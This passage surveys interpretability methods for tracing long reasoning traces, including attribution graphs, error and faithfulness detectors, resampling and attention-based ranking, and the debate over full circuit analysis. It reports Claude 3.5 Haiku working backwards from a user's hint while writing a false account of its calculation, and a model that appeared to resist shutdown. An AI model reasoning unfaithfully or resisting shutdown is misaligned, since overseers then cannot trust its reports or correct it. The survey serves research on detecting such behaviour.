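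Changing the hint is enough to show that Haiku relied on the user's number, and it requires no access to the model's internals. The graph also shows how Haiku used that number, but not why it attended to the hint, because the method takes attention as given.

These examples are good evidence that a graph can expose a false account of a calculation. But they were favourable cases, because the team wrote the problems and had a clear idea of what it might find. Someone auditing a trace of several thousand tokens would often not know which number to suspect. Anthropic has also tried attribution graphs in practice, as part of assessing one of its models for alignment problems such as sabotage and cheating on tasks.

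### Joining graphs at written tokens

A trace with several dependent steps needs more than one graph, because each graph stops at the tokens the model had already written. In the invented trace "Half of 24 is 12. Then 12 plus 7 is 19.", a graph for "19" might lead back to "7" and the second "12". A graph for the second "12" might show that the model copied it from the first. Only a third graph, for the first "12", can show how the model halved 24.

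Joining these graphs is harder than extending a path within one of them. Within a graph, a researcher can multiply the shares along a path to estimate its influence. This calculation does not work across a written token, because the model either writes the token or doesn't. Suppose "12" had a score of 5 and the runner-up had 4. Removing a feature that contributed 0.5 to the score of "12" alone would lower it to 4.5. A model that always picks the highest score would still write "12", and nothing later in the trace would change. Removing a feature that contributed 1.5 would lower the score to 3.5, which would change the token and perhaps everything after it.

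Models also usually choose tokens partly at random. If "12" had a 60 per cent probability, a graph can explain why it was likely but not why the model chose it that time.

Dai, Long and colleagues (2025), in *GraphGhost*, automated the joining with a recursive procedure:

1. Start a list of tokens to trace that contains only the final answer.
2. Take a token from the list. If it belongs to the question, leave it alone.
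3. Otherwise, build an attribution graph for it and find the earlier tokens that contributed to it.
4. Add those tokens to the list.
5. Add the new nodes and edges to the joined graph, omitting duplicates.
6. Repeat from step 2 until every remaining branch has reached the question.

One example is a problem that the small model Qwen3-0.6B answered with 14, written as two tokens, "1" and "4". The procedure traced the answer back to tokens in the question and in the model's own reasoning, and continued tracing only from the reasoning tokens. The model had copied the numbers 30 and 28 in its reasoning from the question, while 1, 2, 3 and 4 followed one another as a sequence. The "1" in "14" depended on the equals sign before it.

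A joined graph may explain little, as the last of these links shows. An equals sign makes a number likely to follow but doesn't determine which number. The joined graph also leaves out edge strengths. It can show which tokens the answer depended on, but a reader would have to return to the separate graphs to see what calculation the model did with them.

Dai and colleagues tested the selected tokens by giving the model only those and checking whether its answer stayed the same. These tokens preserved the answer more often than random tokens or the tokens that received the most attention, especially on mathematical problems. However, the attention baseline was weak because it used only the average attention in the last layer.

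They also switched off activity at particular tokens and layers. Doing this at full stops in layer 25 corrected the answer to a problem about crayons from 19 to 17, and doing it at the word "the" in layer 20 made the model switch from English to Chinese. Across the ten highest-ranked combinations of token and layer, the answer changed in an average of 58 per cent of cases in Qwen3-0.6B and 28 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. For the next ten, the figures were 38 and 25 per cent, so the ranking made little difference in the larger model. Some of the effect may be general damage, because setting a layer's activity to zero wherever a common token appears is a drastic change.

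Each sample took between half an hour and three hours on one Nvidia H200 GPU, with length limits ranging from 200 to 900 tokens. The procedure may need a graph for most of the tokens the model wrote, and each graph takes longer in a longer text, so the time should grow with at least the square of the length. If a 900-token sample takes three hours, a 10,000-token trace would take about 370 hours under quadratic growth.

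Following only some of the links would reduce the computation. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) traces attention to improve the training of reasoning models, and removes tokens that have no path to the answer. Otherwise, according to the paper, influence is diluted along long paths or lost in branches that never reach the answer. The same filter could limit which tokens get a circuit graph, but attention to a token doesn't guarantee that the model used the information there.

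Two other projects link attributions without building circuits. *Tokengeist* traces part of a conversation back to an earlier turn by the AI agent, then repeats the attribution from that turn using only the text before it, so each repetition covers less text. On conversations that the measured model generated itself, this recursive method did better than a single pass in all four tests. This is evidence that tracing in stages can find sources that a single pass from the end misses.

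*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) does this for models that reason about images. It adds up the attribution along all paths between tokens, including paths through the written reasoning, and scores each token by

$$u = (1 + \text{In}) \times \text{Out}$$

where In is the attribution that reaches the token from earlier ones and Out is the attribution from it to the text under study. A token with an In of 0.5 and an Out of 0.4 scores 0.6. The added 1 keeps the score of a token with no incoming attribution from falling to zero. This gives a single ranking for the whole trace, but it treats influence as if it passed smoothly through written tokens, which isn't true when a small change leaves the token the same.

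### Comparing right and wrong steps

Researchers can avoid the joining problem by treating each step separately. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) built one graph per step and tested whether the graph's statistics could predict if the step was correct. They call the method circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV).

They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which writes out steps but isn't trained for long reasoning. They avoided models that search and backtrack because this can obscure the computation in a single step. The model solved logical expressions made of "True" and "False", arithmetic expressions, and school-level maths word problems from GSM8K.

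For the first two datasets, the researchers labelled steps with both a larger language model and a program, and kept only the steps where the two agreed. For GSM8K, they used only the language model's labels. They discarded every step after the first mistake in a solution, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation from a wrong number should count as correct.

For each step, they replaced the model's MLPs with per-layer transcoders, built a graph at the step's last token with circuit-tracer, and pruned it. They then reduced the graph to a list of numbers of three kinds:

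- general statistics, such as the number of active features and the model's uncertainty about the next token
- the influence and activity of individual nodes, including how many are active in each layer
- measures of how the nodes connect, such as the density of edges and the shortest path from input to output

A standard classifier was trained to predict errors from these numbers. The table gives its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. The last column gives the share of correct steps it would flag if set to catch 95 per cent of errors.

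| Dataset | Steps | Incorrect | CRV | Best other method | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37% |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.2% | 62.6% | 80% |

CRV did better on all three datasets than the other methods, which used either the model's output probabilities or its internal activity without a graph. But it would still be hard to use to detect errors. Among 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong, and to catch 114 of them, CRV would also flag about 3,700 correct steps.

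Some of its advantage may also come from weak baselines. The probes in the comparison, which are classifiers trained directly on the model's internal activity, scored only 53 to 56 per cent. On logic and GSM8K, they did best with token embeddings, which the model produces before its first layer runs.

The graph statistics correlate with errors, but the results do not show a mechanism, because the classifier never uses what a feature means. For example, it might learn that mistakes are more common when many features are active, without having any information about what those features did. Removing the measures of how nodes connect reduced the arithmetic score only from 92.5 to 90.9 per cent, a smaller drop than removing either of the other two kinds of statistic caused. Most of the signal is therefore available without the circuit's structure.

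The correlation also depends on the task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0 per cent on GSM8K, below the best method that needed no graph. One trained on GSM8K scored 45.8 per cent on logic, slightly worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three datasets together did nearly as well on arithmetic and GSM8K as classifiers trained on each separately, but its score on logic fell to 65.2 per cent.

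The graph is also hard to interpret because it is taken at the last token of a step. The model has already written the mistake by then, so the graph may reflect its reaction to the mistake as well as the cause. Zhao and colleagues also tried the last token of the previous step, before the mistake appeared. This lowered the score to 86.0 per cent on arithmetic and 68.7 per cent on logic, but barely changed it on GSM8K. Much of the signal is therefore present before the model writes the wrong step. Part of the signal could arise because longer and harder problems produce both different graphs and more errors, although CRV kept its lead when the researchers compared arithmetic problems with the same number of operations.

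Two interventions came closer to explaining an error. Given $7 \times ((5 + 9) + 7)$, Llama correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers found a very active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set it to zero, Llama added 7 to 14 and reached the correct answer, 147. In another problem, $-(5 + (4 \times 9))$, Llama subtracted 41 from −1 and got −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature made Llama multiply 41 by −1 instead and answer −41.

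These cases show that the two features could change the outcome. But a feature in the last layer acts directly on the scores for the next token, so switching it off may do little more than stop the model from writing "Multiply". Why that feature was active at the wrong time remains unexplained. Zhao and colleagues describe the interventions as a proof of concept and don't give a success rate.

The method also takes a lot of compute. The researchers limited each graph to 4,096 feature nodes and ran backward passes in batches of 16. If every graph reached the limit, each step took 256 batches, or about 74 million for all 290,795 steps. Even so, the graphs covered very little of the model's activity. The transcoders allow 128 active features in each of 32 layers, or 4,096 per token, which is the same as the limit for a whole graph. For a text of 200 tokens, that limit is 0.5 per cent of the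 features that can be active.

Training the transcoders took 32 H200 GPUs and four passes through 10 billion tokens of text. Dai and colleagues trained theirs on only 5 to 20 million tokens per dataset. This required much less compute but probably made their features less reliable on other kinds of text.

### Detecting unfaithful reasoning

A step can be correct and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Shen and colleagues used circuits to look for this second problem. Their system, CIE-Scorer, compares a representation of the circuits with a representation of the written sentences:

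1. Build a small circuit for each sentence, rooted at the last of its selected tokens and with sources only at the selected tokens.
2. Use a trained neural network to turn each circuit into a vector.
3. Average the original model's activity in layer 15 over each sentence, and convert the result into a vector of the same length.
4. Make two graphs of the trace, one from each set of vectors. Each sentence has an edge to the next one and weaker edges to later sentences with similar vectors.
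5. Calculate the distance between the two graphs, and label the trace unfaithful if it exceeds a threshold.

The distance is

$$\min_\pi \sum_{i,j,k,l} \left[\alpha\,(A_{ij} - A'_{kl})^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|X_i - X'_k\|^2\right] \pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}$$

$A$ and $A'$ are the edge strengths in the two graphs, and $X$ and $X'$ are the sentence vectors. The matrix $\pi$ matches sentences in one graph with sentences in the other, and is chosen to give the smallest total. The result is large when matched sentences have different vectors or when the links between them differ. The weight $\alpha$, set to 0.4 or 0.5, balances these two differences.

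They tested the system on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct traces that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The table compares its accuracy with that of CRV and the best of ten other methods on each dataset.

| Subject | CIE-Scorer | CRV | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0% | out of memory | 57.5% |
| Common misconceptions | 78.0% | 68.0% | 67.8% |
| Algebra | 77.0% | 63.0% | 73.7% |
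| Biomedicine | 78.0% | out of memory | 70.2% |

On algebra and biomedicine, the best other method was a language model that judged the text without access to the internal computation. CIE-Scorer beat it by 3.3 percentage points on algebra, a small gain for a method that requires the model's weights and a set of transcoders.

The distance also probably does not measure a gap between what the model wrote and what it computed, because the vectors for the written reasoning come from the model's internal activity too. CIE-Scorer was also trained to give small distances to traces labelled faithful and large distances to those labelled unfaithful. The labels depend on signs that annotators could see, such as reasoning that seems to justify an answer chosen in advance, so CIE-Scorer predicts human judgements of faithfulness. A trace that reads well but hides the real computation, as when Haiku worked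 backwards from a hint, could be labelled wrongly.

The published formula for the circuits contains only the question and the current sentence. If the program follows it exactly, a circuit cannot show that a sentence depended on earlier reasoning. Leaving out that reasoning would keep the graphs small but remove the connections that matter most in a long trace.

Selecting tokens reduced the number traced by 62 to 69 per cent compared with CRV and roughly halved peak memory use, which allowed the system to process all four datasets on one 80 GB A100 GPU. Running time fell by 68 per cent on the questions about misconceptions and by 47 per cent on algebra. Shen and colleagues don't report separately how long the token selection took.

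### Models trained to reason at length

GraphGhost included two models trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, but with limits of 400 to 900 tokens, well below DeepSeek-R1's average. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (September 2026) worked with much longer inputs by patching at selected positions instead of using attribution graphs. They gave Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B passages of about 10,000 tokens and asked them to count the records scattered through the text. In thinking mode, the models listed the records before giving a total.

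A list suits patching, unlike free-form reasoning, because each item has the same role as the one before it. Researchers can therefore copy activity between corresponding positions.

At the token just before each item, Shan and colleagues found attention heads that attended to the next record in the passage. Disabling 128 of these heads in Qwen, starting at a chosen item, raised the failure rate for the next item by 60 percentage points. Disabling random heads in the same layers raised it by 10 points. In Gemma, disabling six heads raised it by 80 points, compared with 6.7 for random heads.

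They then used lists without numbers to test whether the models kept track of their place internally. They copied the activity at the end of one item to the end of the item before it. For example, a model that had just listed the third record received the activity from the end of the fourth. Qwen skipped the fourth record and listed the fifth in 24 of 30 trials, and Gemma made the corresponding skip in 21 of 30. When they copied in each item's own activity instead, Qwen skipped in none of its trials and Gemma in two. After a successful skip, the models nearly always continued in order from the new place.

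The written list also mattered for the total. With the finished trace held fixed, erasing activity at the original records left Qwen's accuracy at 97 per cent, while erasing activity at the trace reduced it to 1 per cent. Gemma's accuracy stayed at 70 per cent in the first case and fell to 15 per cent in the second. This is strong evidence that both models used their written reasoning on this task.

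Counting is unusually easy to divide into steps, and Shan and colleagues left out traces they could not parse and passages where a model reflected on its own work. The copied activity contained information about the record itself as well as its place in the list, so the experiment doesn't isolate the count. The researchers leave it to future work to find the circuit that updates the count.

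## Cheaper methods that rank sentences and spans

Several groups have looked for the important parts of a long trace without building circuits. Their methods score each sentence or span by how much it affected the answer or the later text, and they don't require a transcoder or labeled features. Researchers can use the scores to decide which parts of a trace to examine, but not to determine what the model did in those parts.

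### Resampling a sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) scored whole sentences, which tend to contain one reasoning step each. They studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces. They chose ten maths problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

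In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five base-16 digits at four binary digits each make 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three digits. A method that ranks sentences in such a trace should pick out the one that leads the model away from 20.

A simple way to find important sentences is to stop the model after each sentence, make it answer immediately, and see when its answers change. By this test, calculations mattered most. But an earlier step may already determine a calculation's result. For example, if the model plans to convert a number to decimal and then always converts it correctly, the plan determines the outcome, but the forced answers change only after the conversion.

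Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish its reasoning:

1. Cut the trace just before a sentence $S$ and have the model write 100 continuations, each ending in an answer.
2. Cut the trace just after $S$ and have the model write another 100.
3. From the first set, discard continuations that begin with a sentence close in meaning to $S$.
4. Compare the answers in the two sets.

The score, which they call counterfactual importance, is

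$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ replaced}) \,\|\, p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ kept})\big)$$

Suppose the model gives the answer 19 in 90 per cent of continuations that keep the sentence, and the answer 20 in the other 10 per cent. The score is 0.51 if replacing the sentence makes the two answers equally common, and zero if it doesn't change how often each appears.

On this measure, plans and expressions of uncertainty, such as a decision to go back, scored higher than calculations and recalled facts. This is consistent with the other test, because the model's answer can become clear when it does the calculation even if an earlier plan determined which calculation to do.

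Resampling takes a lot of text. The sentences in the study averaged about 29 tokens, so a trace of 100 sentences would have 2,900. The continuations after one sentence also serve as the continuations before the next, so each cut needs only one set of 100. If every continuation is as long as the text it replaces, the total is

$$100 \times 29 \times (100 + 99 + \dots + 1) \approx 14.6 \text{ million tokens}$$

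This total is about 5,000 times the length of the trace, and it grows with the square of the number of sentences, so a 10,000-token trace would need about 170 million tokens. Resampling doesn't take much less computation than circuit tracing. A capped graph for the last token of the 2,900-token trace would take 7,500 backward passes over at most 2,900 positions each, or up to 22 million positions in total. But for a similar amount of computation, resampling gives a score for every sentence, and it doesn't require access to the model's weights.

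Even 100 continuations leave some noise. If the true share of correct answers is 50 per cent in both sets, the measured shares will typically differ by about 7 percentage points by chance. The noise is worse for a sentence the model nearly always writes, because step 3 then discards most of the first set.

### Attention to a sentence

The second measure in *Thought Anchors* requires a single forward pass over the finished trace. For each attention head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention between every pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from later ones. They counted only pairs at least four sentences apart so that nearby text would not dominate.

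Some heads concentrated their attention on a few sentences. The researchers called these receiver heads and identified them by their kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far above the rest. Receiver heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and little to calculations. Switching them off reduced accuracy more than switching off random heads.

Attention to a sentence is weak evidence that the sentence mattered. A sentence's score from the receiver heads correlated at only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling. The 16 most selective heads had an average correlation of 0.60 with one another, but randomly chosen heads reached 0.45.

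For the third measure, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and recorded how the model's predictions changed for each later sentence. A 100-sentence trace of 2,900 tokens takes 100 passes, which together process about a fiftieth of the tokens that resampling needs. The model also processes existing text in parallel, which is faster than writing new text.

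Blocking attention measures direct effects, while resampling also includes effects that pass through other sentences. The two methods' scores had an average correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, given that the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Still, a researcher choosing ten sentences for circuit tracing would often get different ones from each method.

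### Models that recover from changes

Scores based on the final answer can also mislead, because a model can lose a sentence it was using and still reach the same answer another way. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) that reasoning models are good at this. They tested nine open models on 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models could solve. They altered each trace in seven ways at five points, deleted the rest of the trace, and had the same model continue eight times.

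In most cases, at least five of the eight continuations still reached a correct answer on nearly all the problems. Early changes did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the worst at recovering. The strongest models stayed above 99 per cent accuracy even after five wrong steps, with time to reason between them.

The models often began to recover by expressing doubt. When the researchers replaced a step with a paragraph about slavery and the US Constitution, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and returned to it. In unaltered traces, about 15 per cent of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences.

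Recovery also made many traces longer. The table shows the average change in length for two of the models, excluding the inserted text.

| Change to the trace | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | −0.3% | +8% |
| Wrong step | +9% | +16% |
| False mathematical fact | +15% | +18% |
| Start of unrelated reasoning | +21% | +35% |
| Random characters | +34% | +6% |
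| Wikipedia paragraph | +124% | +167% |
| Paraphrase of all the text so far | −60% | −44% |

The paraphrase reduced accuracy most consistently, although it was meant to be harmless. The language model that rewrote the text had removed much of the doubt, and the reasoning model continued in the same confident style. A sentence's tone can therefore be part of why it matters, and a researcher who looks only for facts and calculations would miss this.

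Suppose a sentence in a trace states a correct intermediate result, and the model reliably recalculates that result whenever someone replaces the sentence. Resampling would give the sentence a score near zero, although the model used it in the original trace. Backup heads cause the same problem in circuits. The extra text needed for recovery would suggest that the sentence had contributed, but a score based only on answers doesn't measure that text.

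These recovery rates may overstate the effect on *Thought Anchors*, which used problems the model often got wrong, so a change was more likely to affect the answer. Blocking attention partly avoids this recovery because the later text is fixed and the model cannot correct itself by writing new text. But if a trace states the same number three times, blocking one mention leaves the other two available.

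### FlashTrace

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents FlashTrace, a method for tracing a long answer back to the prompt, for example to find which of several documents the answer came from.

Most attribution methods explain one output token at a time, so a span of 5,000 tokens takes 5,000 runs. They also tend to give most of the credit to the reasoning just before the answer. In a pilot example, reasoning tokens received about 80 per cent of the credit, and over 90 per cent when the reasoning was longer. That left little credit for the prompt, where the facts had come from.

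FlashTrace deals with the first problem by changing the order of a calculation. An attention head adds $A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$ to position $i$ from position $j$. The vector $W_O W_V\, x_j$ is the same for every target, so the contribution to a whole span $S$ is

$$Z_j = \left(\sum_{i \in S} A_{ij}\right) W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The program adds up the attention shares first, which are single numbers, and multiplies the large vector only once. It then compares $Z_j$ with $Y$, the sum of the model's internal vectors over the span:

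$$\text{score}_j = \max\left(0,\; \|Y\|_1 - \|Y - Z_j\|_1\right)$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of a vector's absolute values. If $Y = (3, 1)$ and $Z_j = (2, 0)$, removing the contribution shrinks the total from 4 to 2, so the score is 2. If $Z_j = (-1, 0)$, removing it increases the total, so the score is zero. Pan and colleagues calculate these scores at every layer and combine them.

To trace the reasoning's credit back to the prompt, they run the calculation again with the reasoning as the target, weighting each reasoning token by the credit it received in the first run. Suppose the first run gives 10 per cent of the credit to the prompt and 90 per cent to the reasoning. If the second run gives 40 per cent of its credit to the prompt, the prompt's total is $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.40 = 0.46$. Further runs can trace more of the remaining credit back to the prompt.

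For a 5,000-token span after a 100-token prompt, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds on a machine with five Nvidia A800 GPUs. The fastest comparable method, Information Flow Routes (IFR), took more than 38 minutes. The published speedup of over 130 times comes from this comparison, but the gain depends on the length of the target. On a question-answering test with 4,096 tokens of context, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds and IFR took 12.7 seconds, while AttnLRP, which passes relevance scores backwards through the model, took 2.6 seconds.

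Pan and colleagues compared FlashTrace with seven other methods, but two that use integrated gradients ran out of memory on most samples. The other baselines included methods that delete sentences, replace words with plausible alternatives or vary the length of the context. In the tests below, the researchers knew which prompt tokens contained the evidence. Each score is the percentage of those tokens that a method ranked in its top 10 per cent, so a random ranking would score about 10.

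| Task | FlashTrace | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Look up two items | 48.3% | 47.1% (IFR) |
| Look up eight items | 7.5% | 7.6% (AttnLRP) |
| Follow a chain of 4 variables | 75.5% | 25.3% (IFR) |
| Follow a chain of 10 variables | 51.4% | 17.3% (AttnLRP) |
| Combine facts from several documents | 38.4% | 33.5% (context length) |

FlashTrace was far better at following chains of variables, where each takes its value from the one before. It had little or no advantage on simple lookups, and with eight items it did slightly worse than chance. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it has trouble when the evidence is spread over many tokens. It can also give too much credit to punctuation and connecting words.

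A second test removed the highest-ranked prompt tokens in stages and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. The score is the average remaining probability, so lower is better. On competition maths problems, FlashTrace (0.348) and IFR (0.354) scored almost the same. On questions that required several facts, FlashTrace scored 0.128 and IFR 0.146.

Recursion contributed little on those same questions. FlashTrace scored 0.127 with no recursion, 0.128 with one extra run and 0.133 with three. A related score that also accounts for the size of the credit improved only from 0.209 to 0.205 with one extra run. Nearly all of FlashTrace's advantage on this dataset therefore came from treating the span as a whole. Recursion may matter more for long chains of variables, but Pan and colleagues did not report that comparison.

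The accuracy tests for FlashTrace also used much shorter reasoning than the 5,000 tokens in the speed test. In the analysis by length, the longest group of traces began at 251 tokens for one dataset and 399 for another. FlashTrace is fast enough for long traces, but these tests don't show that its rankings remain accurate on them.

### CAGE

FlashTrace treats the whole reasoning trace as one weighted target, so a user cannot see which step led to which. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) keeps the steps separate. Despite the title, the nodes of its graphs are pieces of text, usually sentences, rather than features inside the model.

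CAGE scores how much each earlier sentence influenced each generated one, using any existing attribution method. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. It then sums influence along all paths, as Ameisen and colleagues do to rank features in a circuit graph.

Suppose 20 per cent of the influence on an answer comes directly from fact 1 in the prompt and 80 per cent comes from a reasoning step. If 25 per cent of the influence on that step came from fact 1 and 75 per cent from fact 2, then fact 1's total influence on the answer is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.4$ and fact 2's is $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$. A method that counted only direct influence would give fact 2 a score of zero.

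Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3. It improved the methods' scores by as much as 134 per cent, with average gains of up to 40 per cent. The improvement makes sense for tasks where the answer depends on written steps. But CAGE sets negative attribution scores to zero, which removes the many sentences in long traces that make an answer less likely, such as "20 can't be right".

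No study directly compares CAGE and FlashTrace. In the closest test, Pan and colleagues traced every reasoning token separately, a method they describe as similar in concept to CAGE but finer-grained. This took 11.2 seconds per example instead of 0.72 and improved the deletion score from 0.128 to 0.116. The slower method may well be worth the extra time for traces of a few hundred tokens.

### Stream

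Even a method that only examines attention can run out of memory. At two bytes per entry, one head's attention pattern over 100,000 tokens takes up 20 GB, and Google's Gemma 3 4B has 272 heads. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) avoids storing the full pattern by searching for its strongest parts.

Stream divides the text into blocks of, for example, 32 tokens, or about a sentence. For each block, it looks for the $k$ earlier blocks with the strongest attention links. It splits the earlier text into $k$ sections, cuts each in half, tests one block from each half, and keeps the best $k$ halves. It repeats this until the sections are single blocks. With $k = 8$ and 10,000 tokens, this takes about 9 rounds of 16 tests, or 144 tests, compared with up to 313 for testing every block. With 100,000 tokens, it takes about 192 tests instead of up to 3,125.

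Stream then runs the model using only the selected links and looks for the smallest $k$ at which the model still writes the same next two tokens. The search takes a few forward passes. Draye and colleagues had made attention sparse by training the model further, whereas Stream leaves the weights unchanged.

Rosser and colleagues studied reasoning traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They could remove 97 to 99 per cent of the attention links, and the sentences that attracted the most attention in the full pattern still stood out. They could remove 90 to 96 per cent when the model had to find one fact hidden in a long text.

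Matching two tokens is a lenient test for a reasoning trace, since the next two might be "so the". In Rosser and colleagues' experiments, the model usually reproduced its whole output once it got two tokens right, which makes the test more reasonable for short answers. The search can also miss a block, because it judges each half by a single sample. Stream leaves out the MLPs, and the researchers make no causal claims for it. They found that different receiver heads stood out at different lengths, so a head identified on short traces may not be the one to watch on long ones.

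### Reading the type of step from hidden states

Another method that takes little compute is to train a probe on the model's internal activity. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used probes to identify which of eight kinds of step a model was writing, such as recalling a formula, breaking a problem into parts, making a deduction or doing arithmetic.

GPT-5 labelled the steps in 500 to 700 correct responses per model and dataset. For each kind of step, the researchers used at most 300 examples to find a direction in the model's activity that separated that kind from the others. On new steps, the directions for Qwen3-8B had an average AUROC of 93.7 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A classifier using only the words scored 84.9, and one using only the step's position in the trace scored 71.8.

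The separation was clearest in the middle layers, where the same word had different representations in different kinds of step. Blocking attention to the previous 30 tokens weakened the signal at the start of a new step, so part of it came from the preceding text. GPT-5's labels are approximate. They matched the majority human label on 76 per cent of the 84 steps that people also labelled.

The probes worked almost as well on steps with factual errors, scoring 95.5 per cent compared with 97.1 per cent for similar steps without them. A probe can therefore identify arithmetic without showing whether the arithmetic is right. It also does not show that the trace is faithful. The labels come from the written text, which the model has as input, so the model's activity could match the text even if it had reached the answer some other way. Jeong and colleagues did not test whether changing the activity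 along these directions changes the reasoning.

### Whether full circuits repay their cost

Each method in this table would help with the question about 66666, but each leaves something that researchers would need circuit-level evidence to explain.

| Method | What researchers could find out | What they would need a circuit for |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Whether the model would still answer 19 without a given sentence | Which internal steps led from that sentence to the next calculation |
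| Receiver heads | Which sentences later text attends to most | What made the heads attend there and what they copied |
| Blocking attention | Which later sentences depend directly on this one | Whether they use its number, its plan or its tone |
| FlashTrace | Which words of the question contributed to the whole solution | How the model combined those words |
| CAGE | Which written steps connect the question to the answer | Whether the model computed those steps as written or worked backwards from a guess |
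| Stream | Which distant passages it needs for its next two tokens | What the MLPs do with the information from those passages |
| Probes | Whether the model is recalling a rule or doing arithmetic | What makes it switch from one to the other |

Researchers disagree about how often they need the answers in the last column. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) proposed starting from a concrete safety problem and measuring progress on tasks that stand in for it. They recommended trying simple methods first, such as reading the trace, changing the prompt or training a probe, and moving to more complicated ones only if those fail. Nanda and his colleague Arthur Conmy had also worked on *Thought Anchors*.

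The team had practical reasons for the change. Earlier that year it had cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, after probes built on their features did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests. The team had also investigated a model that appeared to resist being shut down, and had not needed a circuit to explain the behavior. Team members read the model's reasoning, varied the instructions, and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority.

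Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had worked on the weight-sparse transformers, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compared behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each result rules out few possibilities, and a programmer may never think to check the assumption that is wrong. A debugger shows the program's state directly. He also argued that researchers who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working on future models. As evidence of progress, he pointed to smaller circuits that still account for a model's behaviour.

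The example of Claude 3.5 Haiku working backwards from a user's hint supports both positions. Changing the hint exposed the false reasoning without a circuit, but someone had to suspect the hint first. A circuit is most valuable when nobody knows what to vary. This is common in long traces, where circuits are also hardest to build and read. Gao's argument therefore supports further research more strongly than it supports using today's graphs on these traces.

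Work on neurons in 2026, including Goodfire's claim that most of them have one main function, has made circuit tracing look less computationally demanding, though tracing long texts still takes a lot of computation. Pan and colleagues suggest using FlashTrace to find the relevant part of the input and then tracing circuits only there. This would save most of the computation, provided that FlashTrace selects the right part.

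Anthropic has remained the most prominent supporter of reverse engineering. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, were more cautious about their own tools. They thought that methods like theirs could eventually help auditors find worrying reasoning that a model's written text does not reveal. But their best guess in 2025 was that the methods were not yet adequate for discovering safety problems when the stakes are high, though they saw no reason in principle why better versions could not do so.
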